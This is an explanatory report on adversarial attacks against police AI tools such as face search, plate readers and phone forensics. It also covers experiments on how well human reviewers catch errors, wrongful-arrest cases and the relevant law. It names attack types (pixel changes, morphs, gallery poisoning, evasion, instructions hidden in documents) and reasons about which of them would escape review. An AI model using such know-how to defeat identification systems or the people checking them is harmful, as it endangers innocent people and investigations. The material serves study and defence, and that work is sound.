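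Even if the frame worked on the road, an investigator might still find the car by searching for its make, model and colour. A car with no readable plate might even attract attention.

### Adversa's claim about PimEyes

In 2021, Adversa, an Israeli AI security company, said it had fooled PimEyes, a face-search service with a database of more than 900 million images. SecurityWeek's *Becoming Elon Musk* describes the demonstration. The company first uploaded an ordinary photograph of its chief executive, Alex Polyakov, to make sure his face was in the database. It then altered a second photograph, which still looked like Polyakov to a person. When PimEyes found this picture online, it reportedly identified the face as Elon Musk's.

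This attack targeted the gallery. The equivalent for police would be one person's photograph appearing on the candidate list when they search for somebody else.

Adversa said the attack required no knowledge of the PimEyes model. Laboratory work on transfer makes that plausible, but one altered photograph isn't enough to establish a success rate. SecurityWeek doesn't report how many photographs or target identities Adversa tried, how high the picture ranked in a search for Musk, or whether a search for Polyakov still found it. Adversa withheld its method and said it planned to publish a technical paper. It also stood to gain from publicity about weaknesses in AI systems, so the result is best treated as a vendor's claim.

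### Clothing sold as protection

The noRecognition project also sells T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters. According to Fast Company Middle East, a crowdfunding campaign with a $5,000 goal had raised more than $40,000. The camera test that brought the project publicity used a car, not clothes. The best simulated result against the commercial camera's detector was for full-coverage garments, which cover much more of the wearer than a neck gaiter does.

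Each item has its own pattern, so a test of one shirt wouldn't show whether the next customer's shirt works. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. That may slow countermeasures, but it also stops outsiders from testing those patterns.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, security technologist Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. He was writing about adversarial clothing in general, a day before Swearingen unveiled his project. Schneier argues that nobody has reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even a good test result may not hold for the next version of the software. The removed Flock camera had software for receiving updates, which supports his second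 point. The wearer would probably get no warning that an update had made a pattern useless.

Some clothing is meant to make plate readers record junk data. At an earlier DEF CON, designer Kate Rose launched dresses and shirts covered in imitation number plates, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras, is cautious about this approach. Its article *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) says that a popular video of such shirts gives no data on how consistently they work. It adds that many systems also check for features such as a vehicle's shape and speed, which a pedestrian can't imitate. The removed camera did once crop a flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag as if it were a plate, but that patch was on a vehicle, and a wrong crop doesn't always lead to a false plate number in the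 database.

Researchers have made similar complaints about academic work. A 2020 review of attacks on surveillance AI recommended testing on people of different heights, weights and body shapes, including users of mobility aids, and in varied real environments (VentureBeat, *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI*, 2020). The review also found that the popular press covered almost any laboratory attack uncritically (Biometric Update, *Biometrics researchers play too fast and loose with flashy findings*). In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026), Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues tested disguises in real-life conditions and concluded that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

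### What a test of gunshot sensors should measure

Police also use microphones that detect gunshots, and someone might play a recording to trigger one and send officers to the wrong place. Flock has added signs of distress, such as screaming, to the alerts from its version, Raven, according to BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras*. This could make the problem worse, since films also contain screaming.

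A useful test would report how often recorded and imitation shots caused an alert, and at what distance and volume. It would also need real shots fired at the same places, because a sensor that doesn't respond to any recordings may also miss real shots. If the system locates a shot by comparing when the sound reaches several microphones, the test should cover the whole network, because a loudspeaker beside one microphone might not fool it.

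### Why outsiders struggle to test these products

Flock leases its cameras to customers and operates them itself, according to a PCMag article quoted in beSpacific's *Creepy Reality Behind the License Plate Cameras in Your Town* (2026). Researchers therefore can't easily obtain one that is in service. Testing a camera alone would also leave out the processing on Flock's servers, where a false detection might be corrected or a plate misread.

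The noRecognition team could evidently see the camera's confidence scores, which a passing driver can't. The press accounts don't explain how the team got this access or whether the camera ran the same software as the cameras police use. A test on older software might overstate or understate the current risk.

Flock responded to the investigation of the removed camera that unauthorised removal and tampering are illegal. It added that it has a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities and had received no report under it. Its point about theft is fair, but a reporting policy doesn't give researchers a working system to test.

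Police customers are in a better position to run such tests. A force could drive cars past its own cameras, with and without a suspicious pattern, and log every pass. It could then compare the log with its search results to see which passes are missing or inaccurate. This would test the camera and the servers together without access to Flock's code, though the force would have to repeat the test after software updates.

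## Experiments on the people who check the output

A thorough test of a police force's cameras and servers would still leave out the officer who checks the result. Police in Britain and New York rely on such people to notice the software's mistakes. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, but mostly with passport staff and members of the public rather than police.

### Choosing from a list of eight faces

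In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants saw an applicant's photograph with a list of eight candidates. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only strangers. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or decide that the applicant wasn't listed.

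| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, yet did no better than untrained people. Someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50% but identified no one.

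The examiners did better because they chose fewer innocent people, but they overlooked the right person about as often as everyone else did. Their skill would therefore help more against an attack that incriminates somebody than against one that hides somebody. But the experiment included only seven examiners, and it can't show whether their advantage came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability.

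Part of the difficulty came from the photographs. The two pictures of each applicant were typically taken six to ten years apart, and two-thirds of the applicants were children, teenagers or young adults. But in a separate test with no time limit for each list, 36 students got only 45% right for applicants in their forties. Police probe images are usually worse than passport photographs.

### Why the wrong faces look right

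Suppose 1 person in 100,000 looks enough like a burglar to fool an officer. Twenty photographs picked at random would almost never include such a person. A gallery of 19 million would contain about 190 such people, and a face search is designed to put them at the top of its results. The officer then has to tell the burglar apart from the people in the gallery who most resemble him.

White and colleagues found a hint of this effect in their results. Participants were correct slightly more often for applicants who weren't white (52.3%) than for white applicants (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more potential lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, but they had not set out to test it.

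Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how gallery size affected 104 students acting as witnesses. The students became familiar with a man's face, then looked for him in a lineup of six photographs. In most lineups, the researchers had replaced him with the most similar innocent man from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 pictures. The students picked the innocent man in 8%, 9% and 20% of these lineups respectively. With the largest gallery, they were more than twice as likely to pick him as to pick the average filler, a person included only to complete the lineup.

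The experiment used only eight suspects, all Black men. It also tested memory, whereas a police reviewer can look at both pictures at once. But police galleries can be hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiment, so their closest lookalikes are probably more convincing.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to compare pairs of clear photographs. Most pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as similar. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches whose scores would have passed only a fairly loose threshold, and 21% of those that would have passed a much stricter one.

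The paper's figures show detection falling from about 92% to 79%, which means the share of missed errors more than doubled. Its discussion mistakenly says that detection fell by more than half. A strict threshold still leaves far fewer errors overall, because the software produced about a hundred times fewer false matches in the stricter range. The share of errors that volunteers missed also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, which police could consider when choosing a product.

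Longer lists also make the reviewer's job harder. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment that gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners found the right person less often and chose innocent people more often. Police who lengthen a list to make evasion harder may therefore lose some of the benefit.

### When the software has already given an answer

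Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether seeing a stated answer changes what people decide. They analysed the responses of 343 volunteers, who each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, identifying the pair as the same person or different people. For each pair, half of those shown labels saw one answer and half saw the other, so the labels gave no information about which answer was correct.

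| Label on the pair | Wrongly judged the same person | Correctly judged the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at seeing differences between faces. A computer's label had the same effect as a person's, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

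These rates show how much a review might help in the earlier example of one man's match, where 1 in 1,000 pictures of other people was crafted to match him. Before review, 950 of the 7,050 matches were correct. A reviewer who approves 72% of the correct matches and 25% of the wrong ones would leave 684 correct and 1,525 wrong. The probability that a match is correct would rise from 13% to about 31%, nearly as high as after the second algorithm. A reviewer might do better if the crafted pictures showed people who looked nothing like the man.

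Real software is right much more often than these labels were, so officers may trust it more. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 volunteers judged face pairs, then saw a simulated tool's answer and could change their own. They knew the tool was right 92.3% of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%, but they would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

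But when the tool was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% of its original level if they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% if they had seen them for two or five. The tool made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference between viewing times could be chance. Volunteers who had called their first answer a guess switched to the tool's wrong answer in 33% of trials, compared with 7% for those who had been certain.

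Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked. A large patch might have a similar effect, so attacks that cover part of the face may affect the reviewer as well as the software.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment that more closely resembled a police search. In it, 149 online volunteers saw a picture of an offender and pictures of three candidates, all presumably innocent. Each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Volunteers thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the offender, but they were no more likely to identify that candidate as the culprit.

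In a second test, the researchers replaced the scores with random personal details. Of the 84 volunteers who identified somebody, 51% chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, about twice the share for either of the others. An attacker might therefore find it easier to incriminate someone with a relevant record. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because most volunteers did badly on an attention check. The two tests also used faces of different races, so they don't show that a criminal record matters more than a score.

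Volunteers may be easier to influence than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker or no evidence of automation bias in studies where specialists did their own kind of work. But specialists can be influenced too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the order of fingerprint search results. Examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match.

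The same paper lists digital forensics among the fields where irrelevant case information has influenced examiners. That influence is a different problem from trusting a classifier's ranking of files.

Police can make the reviewer's judgement more independent. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and having the reviewer record a decision before seeing any other information. A second reviewer should not know what the first decided. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) found that a supposed expert's earlier decision influenced people who were trying to recognise someone from a video, and that good face recognition skills didn't protect them.

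### Spotting a morph

A morph is harder to reject than an ordinary false match because it contains features of both people. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, participants (28, judging by the paper's statistics) played passport officers and compared travellers with their passport photographs. They made errors on 9% of genuine photographs and 8% of photographs of somebody else. They accepted morphs with 70% of the traveller's face about as often as genuine photographs. The other person, who contributes only 30% of such a morph, would probably find the passport harder to use.

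Looking for signs of editing doesn't necessarily help. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, people whose only guidance was to look for images that "don't look quite right" detected morphs at chance level. Even during training, when participants compared two pictures and knew that one was genuine, they made errors about 10% of the time. An officer looking at a candidate list doesn't know that any of the pictures is genuine.

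### Training and experience

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs when comparing them with live people. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy wasn't related to training or length of service. Curley and colleagues cite a review of 12 training studies that found no overall improvement in accuracy and worse results in half of the studies.

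The specialist examiners' results suggest that some people can do this work well, and the findings don't rule out useful training. Police could test candidates on realistic lists, as the passport search paper recommends. It also cites experiments in which feedback improved accuracy. Feedback may be scarce in police work, because an officer who rejects the right person may never find out.

Many users have no formal training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report showing that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

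### Which attacks a reviewer could catch

None of these experiments tested police reviewers on the output of an attacked search. The morph studies used manipulated pictures, but in passport tasks. The table below therefore lists predictions based on how the attacks work.

| Attack | What the reviewer sees | Could review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes that impersonate someone who looks different | Two visibly different faces | Probably, if the pictures are clear |
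| Pixel changes that impersonate a lookalike | Two similar faces | Much less reliably |
| A morph in the gallery | A face that resembles two people | Often not |
| A false photograph under a real name | Two pictures of the same person | Not from the faces alone |
| Evasion | A list without the right person | The reviewer can reject the names but can't find him |
| Instructions hidden in a document | An ordinary document | Only by checking the text the model received |

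Human review is probably most effective against the attack in the first row. An ordinary false match usually involves two people who look alike. An optimised attack only has to make two embeddings similar, so it could match a bearded man of 50 to a clean-shaven man of 20. If the changes are too small to see, the picture still shows the older man, and a careful reviewer should reject the match.

Software can make such errors without an attack. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that even accurate algorithms sometimes match people of different races or sexes. It also suggests that sending only uncertain cases to a person might improve results. Doing so would be risky for police, because a successful impersonation can get a high score and might never reach a reviewer.

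If a clear probe image produces a list of people who look nothing like it, the reviewer should reject them, trace the file and search again. A large gallery would normally contain some lookalikes, so a list without any may be a sign of tampering or a technical fault.

### What the reviewer never sees

Human review can't restore a name that evasion has removed from the list. The chance of identifying the right person is

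P(he is on the list) × P(the reviewer picks him, if he is on it).

Yahn and colleagues' altered photographs kept the right person out of the top five results in about 80% of searches. A perfect reviewer who saw only those five results could identify that person in at most about 20% of searches. A reviewer who picks the right face 70% of the time when it is there would succeed in about 14%.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, explains that psychologists distinguish between two kinds of automation error. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong answer from the software, and an omission error by missing something the software didn't flag. Comparing a candidate with the probe can prevent commission errors, but correcting omission errors requires looking outside the software's results, such as at the original video or the files at the bottom of a ranking.

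Random checks can show whether a classifier is missing many relevant files. Suppose an examiner opens a random 300 of the 100,000 lowest-ranked files on a phone and finds nothing relevant. With 95% confidence, less than about 1% of the 100,000 are relevant, which could still be nearly 1,000 files. If the suspect hid only one picture among them, the check had a 0.3% chance of including it.

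## Recorded cases of manipulation, error and misplaced reliance

Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments because most come to light through lawsuits and news reports, which contain more detail about what police did with a wrong lead than about why the software produced it. An offender or a detective may have made the input false, or nobody may have. Very few of the offenders seem to have been trying to fool an AI model.

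### A correct match to the wrong man

A sex offender in Florida used the dating app Skout to arrange a meeting with an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl, and sent the officer two photographs copied from a stranger's Facebook page. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photographs through the state's shared face-search system and arrested the stranger, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts the cost to him at $45,000.

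The face search correctly identified the man in the pictures, but police assumed that he had also sent them. A second algorithm would probably have returned the same name, and tamper-detection software would have had nothing to find, because the photographs were genuine. Police needed evidence about the account, such as who had registered it and where its user had logged in. The offender may not have meant to mislead police, since he thought he was deceiving a child.

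Balaclavas and cloned number plates don't exploit a weakness in a model either. A morphed passport photograph does.

### Signal's attack on Cellebrite

In April 2021, the messaging service Signal disclosed a way to attack Cellebrite software that police use to copy and read phones. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021), by Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, describes the attack. UFED copies a phone's data onto a computer, and Physical Analyzer lets an examiner browse the copy. The software has to read files in whatever form the phone's apps left them, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in the code that reads it. Attackers had many opportunities because the software included video-handling components from 2012 without any of the more than 100 security updates released since.

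According to Marlinspike, a specially made file in any app on a phone could run almost any code on the examiner's computer. The code could add or remove messages, photographs and contacts in the report on that phone. It could also change past and future reports on other phones, without altering timestamps or causing checksum failures that would reveal the change.

In the demonstration video, the file makes the computer display a message, which proves that it can run code, but nobody alters a report. Signal also had a grievance, because Cellebrite had recently announced that it could extract Signal data. Stanford CIS (2021), an internet law centre at Stanford University, describes the disclosure as apparent retaliation. The claim that reports could be altered is still plausible, since code that can run freely on a computer can usually edit the files stored there.

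This attack targeted ordinary software, not an AI model, but it could do more damage to an investigation than fooling a classifier would. An examiner can still open a picture that a classifier scored too low, whereas an altered report might contain messages that nobody sent, in a case unrelated to the phone that carried the file. An examiner who suspected this could extract the data again with another company's software and compare the results.

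Marlinspike ended by hinting that Signal would place unexplained files on some users' phones. Even if the files did nothing, a defence lawyer could ask whether one of them had affected the evidence.

### Faces that police changed

In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and badly pixelated, and the police face search returned nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with good pictures of Harrelson they found online. They picked someone from the results who they thought matched the man in the video, and officers eventually arrested that person. The department also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

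A picture of Harrelson contains no information about the thief beyond a detective's opinion that the two look alike. The detectives compared the search results with the original picture, which was better than trusting the search alone, but that picture was very poor and the results were people who resembled Harrelson. The arrest doesn't show that the method worked, and it isn't clear whether the arrested man was guilty.

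Presentations by the department's face-search section described other edits. Detectives pasted a model's closed lips over a suspect's open mouth, replaced closed eyes with open ones from an internet search, and mirrored half a face to make a whole one. In one case they used an editing tool to create a left cheek and an entire chin. They also blended photographs of two people who looked alike, in effect making a morph, in the hope of matching one of them.

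The software can't distinguish the parts of a face that the camera recorded from the parts that a detective added, and its similarity score is based on both. An officer who keeps editing a picture until the search returns a plausible name is carrying out a crude version of a black-box attack, even if he is trying to identify the right person.

Some American police departments have allowed face recognition searches with artists' sketches, which contain no recorded part of the face. In 2013, Scott Klum and colleagues used sketches to search 10,000 photographs with a commercial algorithm. The right person appeared among the top 200 results in only 4% to 7% of searches, compared with the 2% expected from choosing 200 photographs at random.

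### How Robert Dillon became a suspect

The case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how a false lead can seem to gain support as an investigation continues. No one appears to have tampered with the picture that led to his arrest. Most of the detail comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing that sets out his allegations against the police, which are not findings. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told WUSF that it could not comment during the lawsuit (*How an AI facial recognition tool*, 2026).

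In November 2023, a man repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance video as it played on a computer screen. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The lead investigator sent pictures of the man to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. The sergeant reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

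That figure was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The state system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so a stranger could score highly whether or not the offender was among them. The sergeant allegedly didn't report how many other candidates the search returned or their scores, so the investigator couldn't tell whether Dillon stood out.

The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied any involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator later requested a photo line-up of Dillon and five other men. The restaurant manager looked at the six pictures and wrote that she was 100% sure Dillon was the man.

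The witness's choice of Dillon depended on the face search, although it looked like independent evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the video. According to the ACLU, police had chosen the other five people in the lineup because they resembled Dillon, so they probably looked less like the offender than he did. Even a witness who remembered the offender well could therefore have picked Dillon.

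Suppose a witness would pick the real offender 60% of the time, an innocent suspect found by ordinary investigation 5% of the time, and an innocent lookalike found by a face search 20% of the time, the rate Argueta and colleagues found with their largest gallery. The witness's pick would then multiply the odds of guilt by 12 if police found the suspect by ordinary investigation, but by only 3 if they used a face search.

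The manager had also given police a good reason to doubt the match. She said the man was a regular customer, which was very unlikely if he lived 300 miles away. If she was wrong about that, her identification was less reliable, because she had been busy during the incident and relied on having seen him before.

The ACLU says the warrant application left out most of what pointed away from Dillon, as the table shows.

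| Evidence | What the application told the judge | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | A "93% match" | The poor quality of the picture, and a police policy that results are only leads |
| Photo line-up | The manager picked Dillon from pictures shown one at a time | She had also seen all six together |
| Manager's account | Her description of the man was similar to the girl's | She had not witnessed the exchange, and called the man a regular |
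| Plate readers | Nothing | They had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days |
| Phone call | Nothing | Dillon's denial and his scar |

The plate records were evidence in Dillon's favour, though they didn't prove that he had stayed at home, since cameras miss cars and he could have travelled in someone else's. The application to the judge also stated that the manager had picked the same man as the face search, which made the two results look like separate confirmations.

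A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. A deputy arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October.

Police could have investigated without relying on facial identification. The man had apparently ordered his food online or through an app, but the ACLU says police never requested the order or payment records. They also didn't look for him in older surveillance footage, although the manager had said he visited regularly.

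The sheriff later said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest. But the investigator also had the line-up, so a rule against relying on a face match alone might not have stopped this arrest.

### The same mistake with better witnesses

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park and later learned that it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The buyer and his brother then picked Richardson from photo line-ups. Their identifications seemed strong because both men had been at the sale.

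Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller met the buyer. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. His wife told Action News Jax that he had lost his job and the family was homeless (*Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*).

The sheriff's office rejected the assumption that face recognition had been the deciding factor, because two witnesses had identified Richardson. But if Richardson resembled the seller, both witnesses could have made the same mistake, so the second identification added less evidence than it seemed to. In Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026), Richardson says that the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him. If so, he would have stood out even to a witness with a poor memory.

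A false facial recognition match can seem to be confirmed even without a witness. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, searched for a woman on video who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums. The software returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. The officer in charge compared the woman with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. The software had already selected Lipps because she resembled the woman, so finding a resemblance in more photographs of her added little. Her bank records were much better evidence because they showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She still spent about five months in jail before her release.

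The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. It says that in more than half of them, a witness wrongly picked the person from a photo line-up. It also calls the pattern materially identical in every case, which is harder to accept because its summaries of some cases mention only an incorrect search result. The count does not measure how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, which would also require the number of arrests that followed correct matches.

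### Misread plates and a film in a police report

Plate readers also misread plates when there is no attack, which can lead officers to stop the wrong car. Officers can often prevent this by comparing the plate in the stored photograph with the number in the alert. This check would not expose a cloned plate, because the two would match. At one California department, a high share of alerts came from misreads, but that doesn't show how many drivers officers stopped by mistake.

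AI software used by police in Heber City, Utah, produced a draft report in which an officer turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) dates the incident to December 2025. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a police sergeant explained that the software had picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background.

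It isn't clear which product wrote the draft. FOX 13 reported that the department had begun testing a program called Code Four, but according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, the department was also testing Axon's Draft One. The same account quotes someone describing a report with a frog and a magic book that granted wishes, but attributes those details to a Harry Potter film. This may be a separate incident or a confused version of the same one.

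The mistake was too absurd to miss and apparently did no harm, but a line from a crime drama might have been much harder to spot.

### Why an attack might leave no record

None of these cases is known to involve an image or file that someone optimised to fool an AI model. In Dillon's case, a poor picture and a huge gallery are enough to explain the false match. The restaurant also had no apparent reason to incriminate him, and fine pixel changes might have been lost when an officer photographed the screen.

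Richardson's case is less certain. The seller had given the buyer a copy of a fake Georgia ID, and according to Biometric Update, journalists covering the case didn't report whether the photograph on the ID used Richardson's face. That omission isn't evidence of a morph, but someone would have to compare the photograph with Richardson's face to rule one out.

To confirm an attack, investigators must first discover that the lead was wrong. They also need the original file, a reason to examine it and a method that can detect the alteration. In a hypothetical example, police discover 20% of the wrong leads that attacks cause and still have the original file in half of those cases. If they examine 10% of those files and detect the alteration in half of the ones they examine, they will confirm only 1 successful attack in 200. After 200 successful attacks, there would be about a 37% chance that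 they had confirmed none.

A lack of confirmed cases would still be some evidence of how common attacks are. Under the same assumptions, 2,000 successful attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one confirmed case. But the assumptions could easily overestimate how often attacks are confirmed, especially for evasion. When an attack removes an offender from a candidate list and police arrest nobody, the case looks like any other unsolved crime.

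Even ordinary wrongful arrests can take years to become public. The ACLU gives dates for 12 arrests since 2019 besides those of Dillon and Richardson, and half of them took at least 11 months to reach the news. In June 2021, officers arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, at the request of Maryland police, but her case did not become public until April 2026. These people knew they were innocent and had a strong reason to complain, but a victim whose attacker escaped by evading face recognition may never learn that police ran a search.

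A defendant who suspects a false match may also be unable to investigate it. According to the ACLU, Willie Lynch maintained that a 2015 face search in Jacksonville had wrongly identified him as a drug seller, but he couldn't get enough information before trial to challenge the system.

Optimised attacks are probably rare because criminals have easier options. One offender on Skout used two copied photographs and a false account to send police after an innocent man.

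## Rules, standards and court practice on relying on these tools

Under a police policy, the face match that led officers to Robert Dillon was only a lead, but it still determined who the suspect in the line-up would be and helped persuade a judge to sign a warrant. Lawmakers can try to prevent such mistakes by requiring developers to build tools that resist manipulation, as a European Union law does, or by letting courts examine what the tools produce. American evidence rules provide for such examination, but usually only when somebody offers the output at trial.

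### What EU law will require of the tools

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*. The fifth paragraph, which the compliance advisers activemind.legal reproduce, requires the systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their output. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks.

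That wording fits some attacks on police tools better than others. A burglar's printed patch is clearly an adversarial example. But the paragraph describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, and filing a false photograph under a real name in a police gallery does not change the training data. The more general duty to resist attempts to alter outputs might cover it. A detective who pastes new lips onto a suspect's face is not an unauthorised third party.

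The paragraph also sets no maximum attack success rate. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a non-binding summary, says that developers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions. That figure won't tell police much about attacks because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out, a model can behave as expected on test data from the original population and still go wrong on altered examples. A police force that wants test results from adaptive attacks should probably ask for them in the contract.

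PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. The Act's own list, Annex III, includes remote biometric identification, which covers searching a gallery for an unknown face. It also includes tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which would probably cover deepfake detectors. Number-plate readers and software that only sorts files don't obviously fit either description.

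These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles says the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support were ready first. Until the new date, police in the EU can't rely on Article 15 to ensure that a face search tool resists attack.

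### Leads that no court examines

In a law journal article, Perritt imagines a robber who shoots a shop assistant in front of a camera. Nobody witnesses the shooting, but the video shows the robber's face clearly. Perritt says prosecutors very rarely show a jury the computer match in such a case. Police instead use the list of possible matches to choose faces for a photo line-up, look into who had the opportunity and motive, or compare fingerprints and DNA. If the fingerprints match, the prosecution can prove its case without mentioning the face search.

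Unlike a fingerprint, a line-up isn't independent of the face match, as Dillon's case showed. Yet a jury may hear only that a witness picked the defendant. Because the prosecution hasn't offered the match as evidence, nobody has to show that the software was reliable. A policy that keeps matches out of court can protect defendants from a misleading number but also hide how police found them.

The defence depends on disclosure to learn that police used these tools. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused. *Defense Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, an advisory from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argues that the government routinely fails to disclose face searches. It says the defence should always be told about a search, because the risk of misidentification undermines confidence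 in the whole identification.

Perritt largely agrees. He would let defendants know whether and how police used face recognition, and let them challenge its reliability if it played a substantial role. If other evidence independently identifies the defendant, he doesn't want the trial to become a general debate about surveillance.

That is a reasonable limit, but someone has to decide whether the other evidence is independent. In Dillon's case the line-up would have looked independent. The defence can't dispute that without knowing that the search came first, so disclosure has to happen before anyone decides how much the search mattered. The rest of the candidate list may matter too. Perritt notes that a match to somebody else would be extremely valuable to a defendant who says another person committed the crime.

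### Is a fallible lead worth following?

Perritt defends police use of face recognition by arguing that the alternatives are also fallible. He says the technology can be more accurate than line-ups or descriptions from the scene, and cites tests with error rates as low as 0.2%. Any method of investigation can lead to a false accusation, and the courts already have ways to deal with that, including review of the grounds for arrest, release before trial and preliminary hearings.

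The defence lawyers reply that nobody has established how reliable face searches are as police actually use them, often with poor pictures. Officers in several jurisdictions have made arrests based mainly or entirely on a match, regardless of any policy on treating matches as leads.

The two sides are partly describing different things. A low error rate describes how the algorithm performs on good photographs, and Perritt himself calls poor probe images the most common limitation. His confidence in the existing safeguards is harder to defend, since they didn't keep Dillon or Jalil Richardson out of jail.

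A case from Fort Myers, Florida, gives better support for using fallible leads, although the defence ran the search. Prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with homicide after a fatal car crash. A witness had told police on body camera that Conlyn was the passenger he had helped from the car, but officers didn't record the witness's name. Conlyn's lawyer used face recognition to find the witness, who cleared Conlyn.

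NACDL objects to calling this a success for face recognition, because police should have taken the man's details in the first place. They should have, but the case also shows when a wrong lead would do little harm. If the software had identified the wrong man, he could have said he was never at the crash, and the lawyer would have kept looking. In Dillon's case, by contrast, police carried on despite his denial. A lead's value therefore depends on whether the next step could disprove it and whether the investigator would accept that result.

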